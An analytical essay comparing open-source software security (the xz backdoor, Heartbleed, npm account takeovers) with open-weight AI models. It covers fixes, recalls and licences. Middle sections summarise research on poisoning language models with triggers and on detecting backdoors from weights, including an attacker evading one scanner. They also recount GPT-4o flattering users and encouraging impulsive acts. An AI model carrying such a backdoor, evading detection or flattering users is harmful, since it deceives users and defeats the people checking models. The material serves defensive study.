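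Freund privately reported the backdoor to Debian and a mailing list for distributors on 28 March, and Debian returned to an older version that day. Some members of the list wanted to publish immediately, but they waited one day, according to Solar Designer (2024). By then, the backdoored versions had been in Debian's unstable branch for a month and had also reached its testing branch, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

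### Which defences failed

Nobody appears to have reviewed the change that added the test files. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit of the package, Debian developer Kekalainen (2025) notes that Tan committed the change directly to the repository. A rule requiring a second approval would have forced someone else to look, but the reviewer would probably have been Collin, who trusted Tan and would have seen two unreadable files in a directory full of them. The best clue was that Tan added new test data without adding a new test. Kekalainen thinks only another xz developer could have recognised that as suspicious.

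The signature on the archive was valid because Tan had signed it. Liguori (2024) warned on the day of the disclosure that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, so older archives were suspect too. Collin said in a statement, which Alexander (2024) forwarded to a security mailing list, that Tan had access only to what the project hosted on GitHub, which limited the damage somewhat. Collin alone controlled the main website and its repositories.

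Debian's identity check did not help either, because it covers Debian's own developers and not the people who write the software they package. Lins and colleagues suggest asking for digital proof of identity whenever a project promotes someone to maintainer. They acknowledge that attackers can steal identities or bribe the people who hold them, and that publishing real names could endanger maintainers of privacy tools. A well-funded attacker could probably get past such a check, but inventing supporters like Kumar and Ens would be harder if they had to pass it too.

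Debian's packagers could have compared the archive with the repository, but Kekalainen concludes that even a diligent packager would not reasonably have spotted the attack this way, because build scripts of this type are hard to read and new ones often appear. A very experienced reader might have questioned the malicious script's header, which gave its version as 30 when ordinary copies were at 3 or 5.

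Debian's developers also argued over whether to stop using release archives. In the mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat said that the attacker would have put the script in the repository instead. Another developer replied that more people now build and test from the repository. The attacker took steps to keep the script out of the repository, which suggests there was at least some risk of someone seeing it there.

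An ordinary reproducible-build check would have missed the backdoor, because recompiling the malicious archive would have produced the same malicious file. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) instead built xz once from Tan's archive and once from GitHub's automatic snapshot of the repository. On NixOS, the distribution he works on, the two results were identical because the backdoor did not activate there. When he set a variable that made the script treat the machine as a target, the library built from Tan's archive was 48 kilobytes larger. Running this comparison on Debian or Fedora would have exposed the backdoor without anyone having to understand the hidden code. But the method works only if the software builds reproducibly, and it cannot find a backdoor that is also in the repository.

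A related remedy is to make the archive itself reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare the two. The database project PostgreSQL already does this. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* recommends the approach because people can then spend their time checking source code instead of masses of generated files.

### Do many eyes make bugs shallow?

The xz case is strong evidence against the idea that open code is safe because anyone can read it. The disguised files were public for almost five weeks, in software that a large part of the internet depends on, and nobody is known to have found the backdoor by reading them. People often take that idea from Linus's law, which the programmer Eric Raymond named after Linus Torvalds in the 1990s and which states that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

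Raymond's longer formulation fits the case better. He argued that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. Freund was in effect a tester, since he was running Debian's unstable branch. Because the source was open, he could trace the symptom into the code, and others analyzed the hidden code within days. With closed software, a customer who noticed slow logins could have done little more than report them.

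Other people had seen symptoms before Freund did. Red Hat's distributions began to show Valgrind errors on 4 March. Testers reported the problem to Tan, who had caused it. Tan gave them a false explanation, replaced the two test files and released version 5.6.1, which Debian adopted on 27 March.

Luck also played a part. Kekalainen thinks that without the half-second delay the backdoor would most likely have gone unnoticed for months or years, and fears that Debian may contain others like it. Nobody can estimate from this one case how often open projects catch such attacks, because the number that went undetected is unknown.

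### Stolen accounts on a package registry

An attack doesn't always take years. Registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let authors publish packages directly, without going through a Linux distribution. In September 2025, someone used a fake security email to trick an npm maintainer into giving up his login. The attacker then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The malicious versions were removed within hours. A week later, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to infect other packages those developers maintained. The US government's cybersecurity agency put the number of infected packages at more than 500.

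Reading the public source would not have protected anyone who installed these packages, because a registry does not guarantee that a package matches its repository. Python developers noted in *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?* that ready-to-install packages on PyPI can contain something completely different from the public source. A model hub is more like a registry than like Debian. Its users usually get what an author uploaded, so anyone who takes over a popular author's account can replace a model that thousands of people download automatically.

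### Protecting the model file

Some defences against these attacks work for models with little change. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data. Loading a pickle file can run whatever code its author put there, so a malicious file can compromise a computer before the model is used. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which contains only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged. Some models also come with separate Python code required to run them, and users have to check that code as they would any other program.

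Signing carries over to model weights just as easily. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it, and users check that their copy has the same fingerprint. This works the same way whether the file contains numbers or code. The check is useful because intruders sometimes break into hubs, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026, and an intruder who swaps a file cannot forge the signature without the developer's key.

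A developer's signature covers one exact file, but people often use derivatives made by someone else, such as quantized versions, which that signature doesn't cover. Buyers of ordinary software increasingly get a bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, report that the equivalent for AI is not yet widely adopted. They surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9 percent of the publishers and 31.4 percent of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and if the respondents were more careful than average, the true figures are lower.

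Any link in the supply chain can introduce a backdoor, and a safe file format and a valid signature would not remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models are more exposed to this risk than closed ones because they often go through many stages of modification by different people in different countries.

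### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without editing the weights directly. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Someone who adds enough documents in which a secret phrase comes before a certain kind of output can teach the model to produce that output whenever the phrase appears. Researchers call this poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models very hard to poison.

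In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

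One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. If an attacker had needed to control 0.1 percent of the data, as previously assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern was similar when the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect on the attack's success.

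The result is solid for simple backdoors in models of this size. Anthropic cautions in its own account of the study that nobody knows whether the result holds for much larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that usually follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

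Even Wikipedia's defences against vandalism give training sets limited protection. If someone copies the encyclopedia while a bad edit is live, the edit stays in that copy after editors revert it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the training data and the model. This is a fair argument for a developer who has the data, but people who download only the weights cannot inspect the data.

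### Reading a change in the weights

Code review requires a reviewer to read a change and see what it does, which a raw comparison of two sets of weights does not allow. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built perhaps the closest substitute so far. A script subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, works out which words the difference affects most, and prints them on one page. A language model then reads this page and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and judges whether the fine-tuned model has acquired some other behaviour that matters for security.

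Bulut tested the method on versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code. He planted a backdoor in some of them that made the code contact the wrong internet address whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The reviewing model flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored versions, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of the 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the new address was intended, it flagged 1 of the 47. The method resembles human code review, in which the reviewer compares what a change does with what its author said it would do.

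The method found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters and none of the 12 that altered a single character of the address. A simple script reading the same page did about as well as the language model. Another test also did about as well and needed fewer resources. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and compared their likely outputs. With that comparison, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47, and 41 of the 48 backdoors in adapters. Bulut did not test attackers who know the method and try to evade it.

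False alarms would also be a problem on a busy hub. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 uploads contain a backdoor and that the method works as well as it did in the test. It would catch about 85 of the 100 but would also flag nearly 2,200 clean models, so only about one in 27 flagged models would actually have a backdoor. That could be acceptable for choosing models to study more closely, but a flag would be a poor reason to delete a model.

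### Searching for the trigger

Other researchers try to recover the secret phrase itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of two small models and identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who kept the backdoor out of the parts of the model that the method scans and filled those parts with noise. The method failed on all 16 of these backdoors, which still worked perfectly. Detection rates from tests without such an attacker, including Bulut's, may therefore not hold against one.

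The largest test of this kind is *ToxScreen*, in which Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave the defender the weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but no training data or clean version of the model. Automated searches for prompts that would set off the behaviour never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are odd strings of text that get past a model's safeguards in general.

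A simpler method did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates to be tested. The method tried about 24,000 random tokens, the words and word fragments that models read, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The test shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates, which is much easier than finding it. Trying 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and three of those tokens can be combined into about 14 trillion phrases. Some of the backdoors responded to a topic, such as a particular famous person, rather than a fixed phrase.

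A scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026 takes another approach, having a suspect model generate text freely in case it repeats poisoned text it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional franchise, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. Scanners may still catch careless attackers. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious, even if nobody finds a trigger. None of these methods can yet certify that a model is clean.

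### Rebuilding a model from its source

A reproducible software build can replace trust in whoever compiled the program. The equivalent for a model would be to run the training again and compare the weights. This takes the training data, the code and a lot of computing power, but most open-weight releases provide only the finished weights. Pythia, one of the fully open research models, is an exception. Its developers published the code and many intermediate versions, so Souly and colleagues could resume training from the halfway point and follow the original procedure exactly.

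Even then, a rebuild would show only that the weights came from the published data. If that data is poisoned, anyone who repeats the training will get the same backdoor, just as anyone who compiled Tan's archive got Tan's program. Someone would still have to check the data, which is at least readable text but may run to hundreds of billions of words.

Rebuilding is much more practical for derivatives. Quantization is fairly mechanical, so a hub could often repeat it and compare the files if the uploader states the tool and its settings. That would cover most of the models made directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, for example. Repeating a small fine-tune is also affordable if the uploader publishes the data, though tiny differences in how processors round numbers can prevent an exact match.

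### What outsiders can check

Defenders of open weights reply that an imperfect inspection is better than none. Kekalainen makes the same argument about software, insisting after the xz affair that people can trust only open source because outsiders cannot audit a company's closed code. The argument has force for models too, because Bulut's and Khilar's methods both need the weights, and a customer who reaches a closed model through an interface cannot use either method. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best then available.

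But open weights are harder for outsiders to check than open source code. Freund could trace a slow login to a particular library and then to particular lines of a script, while a researcher who notices a strange answer from a model has no comparable way to trace its cause. A backdoor in a model would probably not cause a slowdown like the one that exposed xz, because most models do the same arithmetic for every word whatever their weights contain. If the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, even a large number of ordinary users are unlikely to set it off by accident.

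Outsiders have the best chance of finding a backdoor when they can compare a model with a version they already trust. They can often do this with a derivative, and Bulut's two tests rely on this comparison. A large developer's original model has no earlier version, and the people best placed to find a backdoor in it are those who hold the training data.

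## Patching flaws and withdrawing releases

A security fix protects people only once it is installed on the machines that run the flawed program, and free-software projects have a well-practised routine for getting it there. Someone who discovers a security flaw usually tells the maintainers privately. The maintainers write a fix and often share it privately with a few distributors, such as Debian. They then publish the corrected version with a notice describing the flaw, distributors pass the correction on, and administrators install it. The early secrecy is important because once the fix is public, anyone can compare the new code with the old, see what changed, and attack machines that still run the old version.

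### The Heartbleed timeline

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. One side of a connection can check that the other is still there by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request contains the message and its length, and OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent three characters but claimed to have sent 60,000, the server returned the three characters and whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret key. The fix made OpenSSL discard any request that stated a length greater than the message's actual length.

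*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reconstructs how news of the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL spread. The flaw had been in released versions for two years when Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014. Google fixed its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently. Once the OpenSSL team knew that two groups had found it, they released the fix on 7 April. Debian and Red Hat had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu and Cisco had none.

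### Who installed the fix

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. Attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers within a day of the announcement, although the researchers found no sign of attacks before it. Two days after disclosure, none of the top 100 sites still had the flaw, but 11.5 percent of the encrypted sites in the top million did. That share fell to 3.1 percent by 4 June, with most of the improvement in roughly the first two weeks.

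Patching for Heartbleed almost stopped after the first month. Constantin (2014), in *Despite patching efforts, 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed*, reported that administrators fixed almost 300,000 servers in that month, but only about 9,000 in the month before his article in late June.

Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the people responsible for about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They wrote to a random half first and to the rest nine days later. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the first group had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8 percent of those still waiting for their email. Seventeen recipients answered a survey, and all of them had already heard of Heartbleed and done something about it. When explaining why some machines remained vulnerable, they most often said that they did not directly control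 them or that their own scans had missed them.

The researchers did not write to the owners of vulnerable printers, firewalls, cameras and similar devices, which made up 56 percent of the vulnerable machines in their April scan. The owners of many of these devices probably had no way to patch them.

Heartbleed could have leaked a site's secret key, and a patch does not make a stolen key safe again. Yet many operators installed the patch without replacing their keys. Among popular sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure, only 10 percent replaced their certificates, the files that tie a key to a website, within a month. About 73 percent of vulnerable machines received the patch in the same period. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14 percent kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had been stolen.

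Data on another flaw suggest that the last users can take years to switch to a patched version. Log4Shell, discovered in late 2021, let attackers run their own code on servers that used Log4j, a Java logging library. In 2025, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times from the main public store of Java packages, and about 13 percent of those downloads still had the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. Sonatype's earlier figures, reported in SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*, were 40 percent in 2022 and 13 percent almost three years after the discovery, so the decline seems to have stalled.

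Sonatype sells tools for managing such risks, and downloads may outnumber running servers because automated systems can fetch the same file many times. Its explanation is still believable. Developers add a component once and never look at it again, or receive it inside another component without knowing who should update it.

### Who wants the old version

People who leave servers unpatched are mostly careless, busy or unaware, and few of them want strangers to read what is on their servers. An unpatched server also exposes its customers, but the operator tends to bear some of the losses. After thieves used Heartbleed to steal 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the exchange BTCJam, the exchange refunded the money.

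Suppose a developer learns that its open-weight model gives competent help with breaking into hospital networks, and publishes a new version that refuses. The hospitals would like everyone to switch, but that decision belongs to whoever holds a copy of the old version. Someone who has a copy and plans to attack a hospital has every reason to keep it.

Suppose 10,000 servers share a flaw, an attack on any of them would do equal damage, and the fix reaches 9,000. Expected damage falls by about 90 percent, or by less if attackers shift to the other 1,000. Now suppose 10,000 people hold copies of a model, 20 of them want it for break-ins, and 9,000 people switch to a new version. If the 9,000 were a random selection, they would include about 18 of the 20. But people decide for themselves whether to switch, and the 20 decide against it, so expected damage doesn't fall even though 90 percent of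 the copies have been replaced.

The calculation in both cases is:

share of harm prevented = sum over all groups of (group's share of the harm × fraction of the group that updates)

The server owners form a single group, so the result is 1 × 0.9, or 90 percent. For the model, honest holders contribute 0 × 0.9 and misusers contribute 1 × 0, so the result is zero. If another 900 owners patched their servers, nine-tenths of the damage still expected would be removed, but another 900 honest people updating their copies of the model would remove none.

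In most real cases, releasing a fixed version prevents some harm, because some misusers are dabblers who use whichever version an app downloads for them. If 5 of 20 misusers are like this, and all 20 would do equal damage, the fix prevents a quarter of the harm. Newcomers who have never heard of the old version will also get the new one. However, dabblers probably do less damage than people who want a specific file, and those people can learn from a public notice about the fix which version to keep. People who have only the new version may be able to remove its refusals, since Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

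In a few similar cases with ordinary software, some owners of phones and games consoles avoid updates because a known flaw lets them install programs that the manufacturer forbids. Manufacturers can respond by blocking outdated devices from their online services. This would not work against someone running a model offline, who needs nothing further from its developer.

### Repairs for people who want them

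Most people who use a flawed model are more like the server owners. A clinic whose model misreads drug doses wants a corrected version, and so does a company whose model writes insecure code. The usual routine works for them. The developer publishes new weights, the hub marks the old ones as outdated, and users switch.

Switching to a corrected model takes more effort than installing a typical software patch. The OpenSSL fix added one check to the code, but a corrected model usually comes as a complete new set of weights. Further training can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, so careful users will want to repeat their tests before switching. Derivatives also need their own repairs. If IBM corrected a fault in Granite 3.1, people who had fine-tuned the old version would usually have to repeat their work on the new one.

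Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few open base models, a single unresolved flaw can make them fail together. A company that hosts a model can correct it for all its customers, but corrections to an open-weight model spread only if downstream developers adopt them. The developers in Sonatype's data also had to choose whether to adopt a correction, and many were still downloading the flawed Log4j four years later.

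A hub could speed up adoption of a fix by writing to people who have published derivatives of the faulty model, since it has their accounts on file. The Heartbleed emails are encouraging evidence because they raised the patching rate by almost half after eight days, even though the flaw was already famous when they went out. Durumeric and colleagues wonder whether people responded because of that fame, so a notice about an obscure error in a model might get less attention.

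### A rollback that took a day

A developer that runs the only copy of a model can fix or withdraw it without persuading anyone else to act. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to introduce a new version of GPT-4o, a closed model that it offered through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the standing instructions that it receives along with users' messages. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users did not have to do anything and could not keep the faulty version.

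Some users might have liked to keep the flattering version. In a small trial before the launch, users seemed to prefer it, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This makes flattery an awkward problem to fix through voluntary updates. Like a vulnerable server, a flattering model may harm its own users, but some of them enjoy the flattery and would not hurry to replace the model.

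Casper and colleagues contrast this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. It had more than 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face when they wrote, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. It therefore fine-tuned the larger model for harmful purposes itself before deciding to release the models.

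*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what developers can do with a closed model: update its filters, watch how people use it, cut off a user's access or shut it down. They lose all of these options for any copy of the weights that someone else runs. This difference does not imply that gpt-oss-120b has a fault that calls for a recall.

The GPT-4o episode also shows the risk of relying on pre-release tests. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, and the other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI discovered the problem only after the new version was in wide use, but it could still withdraw that version.

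### Three withdrawn models

GPT-4chan was a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan, including its politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, published it on Hugging Face in 2022 after using it to write more than 30,000 posts on 4chan. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on the model's page, critics asked Hugging Face to restrict or remove it. Its chief executive replied that the company would keep the model available but had switched off the tool that let visitors try it on the page. By then, one critic noted, people had downloaded the model over a thousand times.

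Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access and applied it to GPT-4chan. It later blocked all downloads, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever*. *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan* quotes the notice on the model's page saying that access had been disabled. One user complained in the discussion that their program could no longer load the model, and another replied with a link to a copy of the weights on the Internet Archive.

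In an exchange that The Gradient reproduces, Kilcher argued on 6 June 2022 that nobody had named a likely harm that people could not also cause with existing models. If he was right, even a complete recall would have achieved little.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. The next day, in a statement that Android Authority quotes, the team apologised for having missed the required toxicity testing. Several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

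One of those copies was still online in July 2026. Its page, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still offered the model as a paid service. Microsoft had withdrawn the model because of a missing test, not a known danger. Its continued availability shows how hard it is to recall a model, but is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

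Runway built the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, and the model was public for almost two years before its withdrawal. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes it as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse material. Stanford researcher David Thiel had found such material in LAION, a collection of links to images that developers used for training, and called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, but the company described this as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained.

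A replacement page was up by 7 September. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listing showed 3.77 million downloads for this copy in April 2025, and the Hugging Face counter showed 2.36 million that November. These figures cover recent downloads and include automatic ones by software, so they are not counts of people. Still, the replacement was in heavy use more than a year after the withdrawal. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why Runway's page returned an error, someone replied with a link to the replacement.

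The fingerprint check that protects users from altered files also helps keep a withdrawn model in circulation. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive page points to a copy whose fingerprint reportedly matches that of Runway's original. A match lets users trust that the file is unaltered without knowing who uploaded it.

Withdrawal causes some trouble for legitimate users. Many programs downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 by name from Runway's page, and some of their functions stopped working when the model was withdrawn. The developer Dhruv Nair explained that people who had already downloaded the files could keep using them, while others would have to point their software to a different copy. People who meant to misuse the model could do the same.

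A hub can also lose control of many models at once. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing them. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and over 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance warning is a courtesy to honest uploaders, but in this case it also gave the archivists time to copy the models.

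All these withdrawals drew public attention, which may have encouraged people to save copies. An obscure model may well disappear for good when its developer deletes it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible even though copies remain. Nobody has counted how many people looking for GPT-4chan gave up after finding the notice.

### Published code is irreversible too

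Code is no easier to recall than weights. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that contributors cannot withdraw permission to use work they have published under an open-source licence. They give the example of WizardLM-2, which Microsoft had released under the Apache licence. Old software also stays available in practice, as millions of downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions show. If irreversibility alone made open weights unacceptable, it would count against free software too.

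A person who installs a 2013 version of OpenSSL mainly endangers their own server and its users, and an attacker gains nothing by installing it. A model that helps with break-ins is more like a program written to exploit the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL. Such a program also can't be recalled, and the people who misuse it want to keep it.

But the program that exploited the OpenSSL flaw became less useful with each server that received the patch. Defenders can likewise fix the software flaws that a model finds, even if they cannot recall the model. Some systems will again stay unpatched for a long time, and this time an attacker can search for new flaws as well as known ones. Where the target is not software, as with a biological weapon, there may be nothing defenders can patch so quickly.

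Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that would let a developer, after release, require everyone to move to a newer version, add restrictions on use, or end permission altogether. They reject as defeatist the view that nothing can be done by then. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to change. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. This could help with the many honest users, because companies that check their licences would have a legal reason to replace a faulty model. Gagnon and colleagues concede that a changed licence file alone would probably not reach every downstream user. A changed licence would also give someone planning a crime little reason to delete a copy.

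### What it costs to run a copy

Someone who has a copy of a model may still be unable to run it. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. On this view, far fewer people may be able to use a very large model after a million downloads than a small program after the same number.

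The point holds for the largest models, but the hardware needed to run a model can be modest. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time, but running it takes a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes. Quantization can also reduce the memory an older model needs. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 282 gigabytes, too much for three such processors. At 4 bits each, they take up about 70 gigabytes and would just fit on one, although the model may perform a little worse.

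People can also pay a hosting company to run a model, so they need no special hardware themselves. OpenRouter charged $0.62 for a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, from WizardLM-2. Hosting restores some of the control that the original developer lost. A hosting company can refuse requests, cut off a customer or stop offering the model, and there are far fewer hosts able to run a very large model than people who might download it.

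A developer that wants to withdraw such a model should therefore contact the hosting companies as well as the hubs. If they cooperate, most users will lose access because they do not own the necessary processors. Groups with their own hardware and expertise will keep access, and these are the groups that Tse and colleagues worry about most.

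## Licences and penalties for misuse

A developer that cannot recall a model can still attach legal terms to it and sue people who break them. Free-software projects have relied on such terms for decades, but their licences govern how people share a program and leave them free to use it for any purpose.

### How copyleft keeps code open

Copyright law normally forbids people from copying or changing someone else's program without permission, and a free-software licence gives everyone that permission in advance. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the licence text and the authors' notices. A company may improve such a program and sell the result without releasing the source code. Copyleft licences do not allow this. Under the best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code on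 the same terms, so the improvements stay available to everyone.

People who break a licence's terms lose the permission it grants. Gagnon and colleagues note that under version 3 of the GPL this happens automatically, although offenders have some time to correct the breach. Normally only copyright holders can bring a claim, so enforcement falls to individual programmers and to non-profit organisations such as the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL and owns the copyright in many programs. They usually start with a letter, and most disputes never reach a court.

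In 2003, programmers discovered that a popular Linksys wireless router, the WRT54G, ran on Linux and other GPL software, although Linksys had not supplied the source code. Linksys published code for the router that year under pressure from the programmers, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers that people still use. Disputes over other products continued, and in December 2008 the Free Software Foundation sued Cisco, which had bought Linksys. In a May 2009 settlement, Cisco agreed to make a donation to the Foundation, tell earlier customers about their rights, and appoint someone to oversee Linksys's compliance.

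The breach was easy to prove because anyone could buy the router and examine its software, and the offender was a large company that wanted to keep selling routers. Publishing the code also repaired most of the harm. US courts have since backed the legal theory behind such claims. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways, a federal appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open licence may be infringing copyright, not merely breaking a contract.

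Free and open-source licences don't let an author control what people use a program for. The Free Software Foundation counts the freedom to run a program for any purpose among its four basic freedoms, and the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out licences that discriminate against a field of work. A programmer who releases code under the GPL, for example, cannot forbid arms makers to use it.

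### Licences that restrict use

Some AI developers wanted that kind of control and wrote licences that list forbidden uses. Many of these belong to a family called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users can generate their own RAIL licences. Each licence includes ten standard restrictions, including bans on deceiving people and spreading malware, and users can choose from 15 optional ones. Users generated 308 licences in 14 months. The paper also examines 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1 percent had restrictions on use, while 61.5 percent had an ordinary open-source licence.

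Some of these licences borrow the method of copyleft, which the GPL uses to pass on freedoms, to keep restrictions in force when someone modifies the model. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released its StarCoder models under one such licence, OpenRAIL-M. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include the same restrictions, or similar ones, in their own terms. They must also keep the model card, and a modified version needs a card at least as good as the original's.

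People who download The Stack, BigCode's collection of source code for training models, agree to update their copies to the latest usable version, so that code whose owners have opted out is removed from those copies too. This is similar to Gagnon and colleagues' proposal to recall models through their licences, and both depend equally on the honesty of whoever holds the copy.

Meta's licences for its Llama models mix restrictions on use with commercial terms. They incorporate a policy that forbids harassment, among many other things. Anyone who passes on a Llama model must include the licence. A company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Meta.

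Developers seem unsure whether use restrictions are worth having. McDuff and colleagues note that DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, and that Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back.

### Why the two kinds of licence conflict

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that combining a familiar open-source licence with a separate list of forbidden uses usually fails. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the work, gives a complete list of the conditions for passing it on, and does not require anyone to accept further terms, so nothing in the licence binds users to a use policy published beside it. The GPL conflicts more directly with OpenRAIL-M, because the GPL forbids people who pass on a work from adding restrictions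 and OpenRAIL-M requires them to do so.

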